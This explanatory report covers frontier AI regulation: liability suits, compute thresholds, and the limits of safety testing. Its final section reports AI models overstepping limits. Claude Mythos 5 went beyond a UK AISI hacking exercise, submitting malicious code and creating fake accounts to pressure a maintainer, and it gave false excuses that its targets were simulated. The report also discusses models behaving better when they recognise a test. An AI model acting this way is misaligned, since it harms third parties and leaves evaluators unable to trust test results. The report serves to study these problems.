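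A claimant normally has to show that a defect more likely than not caused the injury, so a company can avoid paying for harm it caused. Suppose a flaw raises the number of deaths in a group of vulnerable users from 10 a year to 15. The flaw causes five of the 15 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular death is only one in three. If the families had only these statistics, they would all lose and the company would pay nothing. Chat logs can make an individual case much stronger because they record what the model wrote to a particular person and when, but victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no comparable record.

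*Raine* is now part of a joint proceeding in San Francisco. The court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it alongside suits filed in several California counties. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says the suits concern OpenAI's GPT-4o model and raise common questions of law and fact. Pooling them should make each one cheaper, since the families can share experts and evidence about the model. New claimants were still joining in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from 1 December, describes Lebanese father Charbel Habib's suit over the death of his 15-year-old son.

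A case in a Florida federal court comes closer to the dangers that worry frontier regulators, because the victims were not the chatbot's users. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who committed the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer whose model helped a terrorist would presumably make the same argument. The reasoning on duty in *Garcia* would help the victims, but they would still have to show that the attack was foreseeable and that the developer could have done something about it.

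### The attorneys general and ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. They say it encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

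A consumer-protection suit by an attorney general avoids some of the hardest steps in *Raine*. As a private claimant under Florida's deceptive-practices law, Garcia had to allege a deceptive act, a causal link and actual damage. An attorney general can generally seek penalties for the deception itself, without proving that it led to a particular death. The penalties can also be large, because many consumer laws set one for each violation. If a court imposed $5,000 for each of 50,000 misled households, the company would owe $250 million.

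Consumer-protection suits have already worked against Meta, a bigger company than OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the OpenAI suits as following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta, though 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 Meta litigation and only eight states are suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

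Bernard and Hendrix also report claims about "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. The suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. California has since sued over the break-in itself. Plaintiffs can therefore at least file a complaint about a frontier model's conduct under a law written for misleading advertisements.

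But a deception claim depends on a gap between what a company says and what it does. A developer that openly described a serious risk and then took it would be much harder to sue for deception. One that promised nothing might be even harder to sue, which would give companies an unfortunate reason to say less about their precautions when states are asking them to publish more.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

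The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will give European claimants some help with proof. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and DataGuidance notes that its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

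Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the intended users' needs and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Since a developer usually controls its model's updates, it can be liable for defects that it introduces in an update or fails to fix with a needed safety update.

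Only natural persons can claim, though someone else may sue for them or inherit the claim. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally.

This list leaves out much of the harm a frontier model might cause. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital's network and a patient died, the patient's family could claim compensation, but the hospital could not recover its lost income or the cost of its ruined equipment. A cyberattack that closed banks for a week without injuring anyone might cause billions in losses but lead to few claims under the directive. Someone wrongly refused a loan by software would also get nothing.

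The rules on evidence are the most useful part for claimants. A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer does not comply, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

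In technically difficult cases, if a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect but shows that it is likely, the court presumes it and the developer has to rebut the presumption. A family would not have to explain why a neural network with hundreds of billions of parameters produced a particular reply. A company also cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a third party's act contributed to the damage. That would weaken an obvious defence in a misuse case, although the victims would still have to establish that the model was defective.

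One defence that matters for the most capable models frees a developer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. National law can remove this defence. The test is what science could have found, so a developer gains nothing by declining to look. But a new model's dangerous abilities may surprise the whole field, and in that case the victims would bear the loss.

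The other defence is that the company never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there. An in-house model running only in American data centres would seem to fall outside the directive, even if one of its agents injured someone in Europe.

The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, including some over discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so people bringing those claims must rely on each country's own rules.

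### When the harm is larger than the company

Easier proof does not solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $200 million precaution would remove that risk:

Expected harm = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Expected liability = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The precaution would cost the developer four times what it would save in expected payments. It would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $200 billion.

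Some leading developers are worth more than that, but victims could not collect the full value. Much of it reflects profits that investors expect in later years, and those expectations would collapse on the day of the catastrophe. Shareholders can lose their investment but normally owe nothing more. Once the harm exceeds what the company has, the company pays nothing extra for making it worse. In Noema, Weil therefore calls direct liability "an ineffective mechanism for regulating uninsurable risks".

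People who run AI companies have reasons besides damages to avoid causing harm. They may fear prosecution and disgrace, or simply not want to hurt anyone. Those motives exist without tort law, so the case for liability has to rest on what lawsuits add.

### Making small accidents pay for large risks

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe once a model has caused a smaller harm. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning money beyond what compensation requires. The award would reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked by deploying the model, whether or not it happened.

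In the example, ordinary liability leaves out $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident, in which an AI agent does $20 million of damage to another company's computers and its owner successfully sues. The punitive award would have to be:

$950 million ÷ 0.5 = $1.9 billion

The developer would then expect to pay roughly $1 billion for its flaw, so it would save money by spending $200 million on the precaution. The threat is also credible because the developer could pay the award without going bankrupt.

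According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his liability proposal, existing American law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil addresses the negligence requirement by comparing frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already treats these activities as abnormally dangerous and imposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. A court could plausibly extend that rule to training a frontier model, which few companies do, but might hesitate to apply it to using chatbots, which is now an everyday activity.

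The limits on punitive damages are a bigger obstacle. Courts usually reserve these awards for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. In the example, that would allow less than $200 million on top of the $20 million in compensation, while the proposal requires punitive damages of 95 times the compensation.

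Weil concedes that the proposals are much more controversial than the account of existing law, but attributes most of the opposition to doubts that AI could be catastrophic or that the reforms are politically possible. Someone who accepts the danger can still object to how the scheme would work.

A jury would have to estimate the probability and size of an event that has never occurred. If it put the risk at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall from $1.9 billion to $190 million, and the jury would have no past accidents to check either figure against. Expert witnesses would have to rely on capability evaluations and forecasts, the same uncertain evidence that regulators use. The jury would also weigh that evidence after an accident, when a risk tends to look more obvious than it did before.

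The scheme also works only if warning accidents are fairly common and closely related to the catastrophe. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the developer again could not pay. A flaw that gave no warning would never lead to an award. A company might also find a cheap way to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by keeping its agents away from anyone likely to sue. A sensible formula would therefore set higher damages where the measures that prevent the small accident also reduce the large risk, but a court would need to understand the model very well to apply that formula.

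### Compulsory insurance

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to combine punitive damages with strict liability and a requirement that developers carry more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase. Insurance can influence developers before anyone is hurt, because an insurer that might have to pay would want to inspect the model first and could charge a careless developer more.

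The amounts are daunting. For the $200 million precaution to pay for itself through ordinary liability, the developer's $50 billion would need at least $150 billion of insurance behind it:

0.001 × ($50 billion + $150 billion) = $200 million

That is roughly what insurers worldwide pay for all natural catastrophes in a bad year, and it would cover only one company. Even then, the insurance and the company's assets together would cover only a fifth of the $1 trillion in harm. The incentive would also depend on the premium. If the insurer could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one, it would charge the same for both, and the developer would have no financial reason to spend the $200 million.

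Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. They could rely on expert judgment, as they sometimes do for rare events, but they would probably charge a lot for the uncertainty or refuse to sell cover. If nobody sold it, an insurance requirement would amount to a ban on the model. A legislature might want that result, but it should choose it openly.

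The two parts of the proposal also work poorly together in California, home to several leading developers, where public policy forbids insuring against punitive damages. Unless the law changed, an insurer there would not have to pay the awards meant to represent the catastrophic risk, so it would have little reason to include them in its premiums. Lawmakers who chose liability would also still need an official way to measure dangerous capabilities if the insurance requirement is to rise with them.

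## Does training compute track danger?

A compute threshold lets a regulator decide whom to watch without first measuring dangerous capabilities. That works only if training compute is a reasonable guide to danger, so that few dangerous models fall below the threshold and few harmless ones above it. Critics expect the threshold to misclassify many models in both directions.

Nobody has measured how dangerous each model is, so most of the evidence is about what models can do. It leaves out the safeguards around a model and the intentions of the people using it.

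### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

The clearest evidence that compute thresholds miss some capable models comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks.

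McCandlish gave no total for any particular model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had earlier guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now thinks it was perhaps a quarter of that. If so, even a careful outsider had wrongly placed those models above California's threshold.

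Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started training, a single model above 10^26 FLOP, according to definitions published by the California Department of Technology. If Mythos is above that threshold, the law covers Anthropic, although the duty to publish information at release would not apply to Anthropic's smaller models. A rival that trained only efficient models below the threshold could reach the frontier and have no duties under the law.

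Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. McCandlish attributes this to relying on the 10^26 threshold alone.

McCandlish acknowledges that the disclosure weakens Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, so the 10^25 threshold the company has recommended since June might affect it more than most other developers. The disclosure advertises that efficiency, but it also supports a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

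### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

The research group Epoch AI calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities, citing the link between compute and benchmark scores. This is compatible with McCandlish's disclosure. If one company trains two models in the same year with the same methods, the one trained with more compute will usually be better. But a legal threshold applies one number to different companies in different years.

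Suppose one developer's methods are three times as efficient as a rival's. Its model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be about as capable as the rival's model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but California's law would cover only the rival's model.

The same thing happens over time. Better algorithms, such as improved model designs and ways of selecting data, let developers reach a given result with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

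t = log 10 ÷ log r

If *r* is 3, *t* is about 2.1 years. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about 10^25 a little over two years from now.

The best-known estimate of the real rate is close to that. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months in language models from 2012 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

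| Time for the compute needed to halve | Yearly reduction | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |

Those data end in 2023, and the current rate may be higher. McCandlish says many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more compute, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research. Nesov guesses that new training methods introduced in 2026 helped about as much as tripling the compute. That informed guess covers one set of improvements and doesn't establish a yearly rate. An average rate for predicting text may also differ from the rate for a specific dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software.

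Even the middle estimate is a problem for a fixed threshold. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, about 3.1 years before McCandlish's disclosure. At 2.8 times a year, a result that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 4 × 10^24 now, which is below even the EU's threshold.

### Four ways under the threshold

A developer can also stay below a threshold without inventing better algorithms. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers. The first three reuse earlier training. In model expansion, for example, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it, instead of training the larger model from scratch.

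Distillation takes advantage of earlier training in a similar way. Take the model with 400 billion parameters that cost 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer has it write 5 trillion tokens of text and trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on them:

Writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the new model: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would count both figures, a total of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but not the compute used to train the parent. That total is less than half the EU threshold. A model a twentieth of its parent's size wouldn't match it at everything, but it might come close in a narrow field that the developer chose as the subject of the training text.

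Extra compute at the time of use, which engineers call inference compute, requires no further training. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular network each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

If each attempt by the 400-billion-parameter model took 100,000 tokens, all 50 attempts would use about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a nine-millionth of the model's training compute. Making many attempts works well for hacking because the attacker knows when one has succeeded. It should help less with a biological weapon, where checking each attempt would take laboratory work.

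Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that tries repeatedly or reasons at length. This hundredfold difference is an illustration, not a measurement. But the threshold rules that Ansari compares, including the EU's, do leave a legal gap because they attach no duties to inference compute.

The EU and California treat these techniques differently. New York and Illinois use California's definition.

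| Source of capability | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Not counted, but the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model | Not counted, but a state agency reviews the definition yearly |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Distillation | Counts writing private training text, but not training the parent | No express rule; the wording does not seem to reach the parent's training |
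| Changing an existing model | Another company acquires duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Adds the original training to later material changes |
| Extra compute at the time of use | Not counted | Not counted |

The Commission can partly make up for these omissions by designating a model below the threshold, which the states cannot do.

Regulating inference directly would be harder than regulating a training run, which is one large job by one customer. Inference consists of many small requests, and monitoring them means monitoring what people ask. Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model.

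### Too many models above it?

The evidence of over-inclusion is thinner, partly because outsiders disagree on how many models are above the threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. CSIS's figures for May 2026, which use Epoch's estimates, add up to only about 18. The gap may come from differences in how Epoch and CSIS count models whose developers publish no compute figures. Epoch used users' preferences and developers' computing resources to judge whether leading image and video models might exceed 10^25 FLOP.

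Estimates of this kind are a poor test of whether compute tracks capability. If a researcher infers partly from a model's strong performance that it used a lot of compute, the model will seem to confirm the link. Such inferences have been far off for Anthropic's models.

A count of models above the threshold is also a poor guide to how many of them are harmless. Some probably are, at least in terms of frontier risk. A video generator trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would face the same presumption as a language model, even though it could hardly help anyone hack a power grid.

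The number of models above the EU threshold is likely to grow. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross it within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to this. There is no sign that it has changed it since. The AI Act's text as amended in July 2026 kept the 10^25 figure, and Ansari's September survey lists it as in force.

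Reformers disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). With that change, the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier. Anthropic wants American law to use 10^25.

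Much of this disagreement is about what counts as dangerous. If the danger comes from having one of the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the leading models are trained with more compute. The AI Act is closer to this view because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because models need less compute to gain the ability while the pathogen remains just as deadly. For biological weapons, at least, the second view is more convincing. It implies that the number of covered models will keep growing.

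David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's disclosure four days later casts doubt on that comparison, since some frontier models needed less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. Anthropic's plan would also exempt most small companies through its revenue and spending tests. The objection is stronger against the EU, which has no such exemption.

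### A cheap first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds concede many of these failures. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute an imperfect proxy for risk but the most suitable first filter, because it correlates with capability and developers can measure it early. They would use it to decide which models require notification and testing, then choose safeguards based on the test results.

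Ansari also accepts compute as a useful first screen, but not as enough regulation on its own. Hooker is much more critical, arguing that compute thresholds are shortsighted because they ignore improvements made at the time of use and assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability. McCandlish's disclosure supports Hooker's claim that this relationship is unstable. But an unstable measure can still be useful if someone corrects it often and a false alarm does little harm.

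Suppose the duties cost $3 million for each harmless model they apply to, and that one dangerous model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, or $1 billion in expected harm. If the duties reduced that risk by a tenth, covering the dangerous model would be worth $100 million, enough to justify covering about 33 harmless ones. If they reduced it by only 1%, it would justify covering about three. The case for a broad filter therefore depends heavily on how much the duties reduce the risk.

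Being able to change a threshold easily also matters less if nobody changes it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department considered only public comments submitted before 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure. If algorithms need a third as much compute each year, a threshold meant to capture a fixed level of danger will be three times too high after one year of delay, and the error will triple with each further year.

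Lawmakers could avoid some of that delay by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule for models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. Regulators could plan their staffing around that number. But each time a developer broke the record, the rule would stop covering some models trained with less compute, even if those models could still do serious harm.

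### Who checks the figures

Developers report their own compute totals. In April 2026, Ansari found that none of the EU, the UK and the US federal government had set up an independent technical means of verifying them. If the AI Office asked for more information, it would start with the company's own records. California's department has to consider whether outsiders could verify any new definition it recommends.

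Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical check. Ansari rates them as usable now, since providers already record the chips and hours each customer uses. The records don't cover a developer's own data centre, and no one adds them up across providers. At the speed the Commission assumes for an H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 2,600 chips for 90 days. If a company split that run evenly among four providers, each would see a customer renting about 650 chips.

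Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against a company trying to disguise its work. Counters built into chips would be harder to evade, but they could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. By then the amount of compute worth hiding may be much smaller, which is why backslashN considers McCandlish's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on finding large training runs.

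Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all the computing they use and what each job was for. They say the basic version would be too easy to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error around 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. That would be accurate enough for a threshold, since the Commission already accepts estimates within 30%. The logs would also show how much compute a company used for research and inference, which the total for a single training run leaves out.

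### Other triggers

A spending test would be harder to avoid by distillation or reuse, because it can cover a company's whole research budget. Anthropic's proposed threshold of $1 billion a year would catch a laboratory that trained many efficient models, but it would not identify which of those models were dangerous. It would also miss a company that spent only $20 million, a fiftieth of the threshold, to distill a frontier model, even if the resulting model were dangerous.

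Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already have their accounts audited. It indicates who can afford to comply and is most useful as a second condition that protects small companies.

The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with a product's reach, such as those in the chatbot suits. The AI Act already gives it some weight in Annex XIII, under which the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But one user is enough to carry out a terrorist attack, and an in-house model might have no outside users.

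In November, Governor Newsom proposed baseline standards and independent testing for all AI companies, which would need no threshold (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This would cover efficient models, but a start-up adapting a small model for dentists might face the same testing as a frontier laboratory. The state would probably need another way to decide which companies deserve most of its attention.

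McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. A capability trigger tracks danger most closely. It would cover an efficient, distilled or heavily reused model as long as tests revealed what the model could do. But tests are not always reliable, and a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered.

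Pretraining loss is a possible compromise. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss. They would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a limit based on loss alone could miss a model that became good at hacking during that stage.

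## Can test scores show that a model is safe?

A capability trigger would use tests to find models with dangerous abilities. A pass mark for safety would require stronger evidence, because the tests would have to show that a danger was absent. A good score could show this only if the test measured the right danger, the model behaved in use as it had in the test, and the testers ran enough trials to rule out a rare disaster.

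### A coding test that stopped working

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability in the AI industry from its release in August 2024. Its decline shows how scores on a carefully built test can lose their meaning, although it doesn't measure safety. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real fault in public software. A model writes a repair without seeing the automated checks, and passes if the repaired program passes them. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the release.

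OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks rejected correct repairs for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others tested for features that the description left out. These roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved only the other problems would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

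The problems and solutions were also on the public internet, where developers collect training data. OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden checks required a detail that the problem didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included that detail from the software's release notes.

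Faulty grading makes a model look weaker than it is. This is the greater worry in a test of dangerous ability, because a hacking test that failed to count successful attacks could put a dangerous model in a low-risk tier. Leaked answers make a model look stronger than it is, which matters more in a test of good behaviour, since the model may have learned the approved answers to those particular questions.

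OpenAI now favours privately written tests. They should leak less, but outsiders cannot easily check them for bad grading. In this case, establishing that the grading was bad took at least six engineers per problem. Tests can also go out of date faster than lawmakers can set standards. SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months, roughly half the time the EU needed to produce its first harmonised AI standard.

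### Novices in a laboratory

Most biology tests for AI consist of written questions, and frontier models outperform experts on several of them. A terrorist would also need to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI helps beginners with that work, in the largest public trial of its kind (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The developers' safety filters were off. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core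 tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step, which suggests some help.

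The result is still a reason not to infer a model's danger directly from written tests. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But most participants were undergraduates, and a trained biologist would be better at asking the right questions and noticing wrong answers. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

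Developers have since had to assess much stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

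These decisions are compatible with the trial. It tested models more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and a company can sensibly take precautions before anyone has proved that its model helps. But such trials are too slow to guide releases. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. A regulator that waited for a laboratory trial would usually be ruling on an outdated model. Written tests are quicker, but their scores may be a poor guide to what happens in real laboratories.

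### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that measures the right danger can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran into this problem while investigating an accident in its own work.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models' hacking abilities with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never approved the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

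UK AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious only because they recognised the test.

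Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in September, after an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library. In a simulated version of that incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The 30% figure may therefore be too high as a forecast of real behaviour if the models would hold back when real people were at risk, or too low if they would find an excuse to call almost anything a simulation.

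There is some evidence that Mythos 5, at least, made excuses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. In Anthropic's experiments, making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

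Several researchers have tried to measure how well models recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

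A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it. UK AISI has studied whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as coding assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models. In related tests of Claude models, reported the same month, UK AISI found that every model could tell the test scenarios from real deployment when prompted to, and could not rule out that this ability had affected the models' behaviour.

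Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Its investigators looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the company's system card that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

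Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 0.1% of tests and 0.9% of real tasks. The rate measured in tests would be one-ninth of the real rate, and a regulator who didn't know the recognition rates could not correct for the difference.

### The rule of three

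Now suppose that the test measures the right danger and the model behaves naturally throughout. If the model fails in a share *p* of its uses, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

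The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, which gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, testers therefore need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If people use the model a billion times a day, that bound still allows up to 10,000 failures a day.

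| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
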